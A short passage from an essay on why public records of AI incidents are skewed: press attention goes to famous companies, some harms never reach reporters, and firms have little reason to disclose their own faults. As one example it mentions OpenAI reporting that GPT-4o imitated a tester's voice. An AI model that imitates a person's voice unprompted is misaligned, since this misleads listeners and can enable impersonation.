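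Fame also distorts the sample because reporters are more likely to cover Musk or Google than a small photo app. A picture that a man keeps on his phone may never reach a reporter. Companies could correct some of this by publishing the faults they find themselves, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o imitated a tester's voice, but they have little reason to publish many while their competitors don't.
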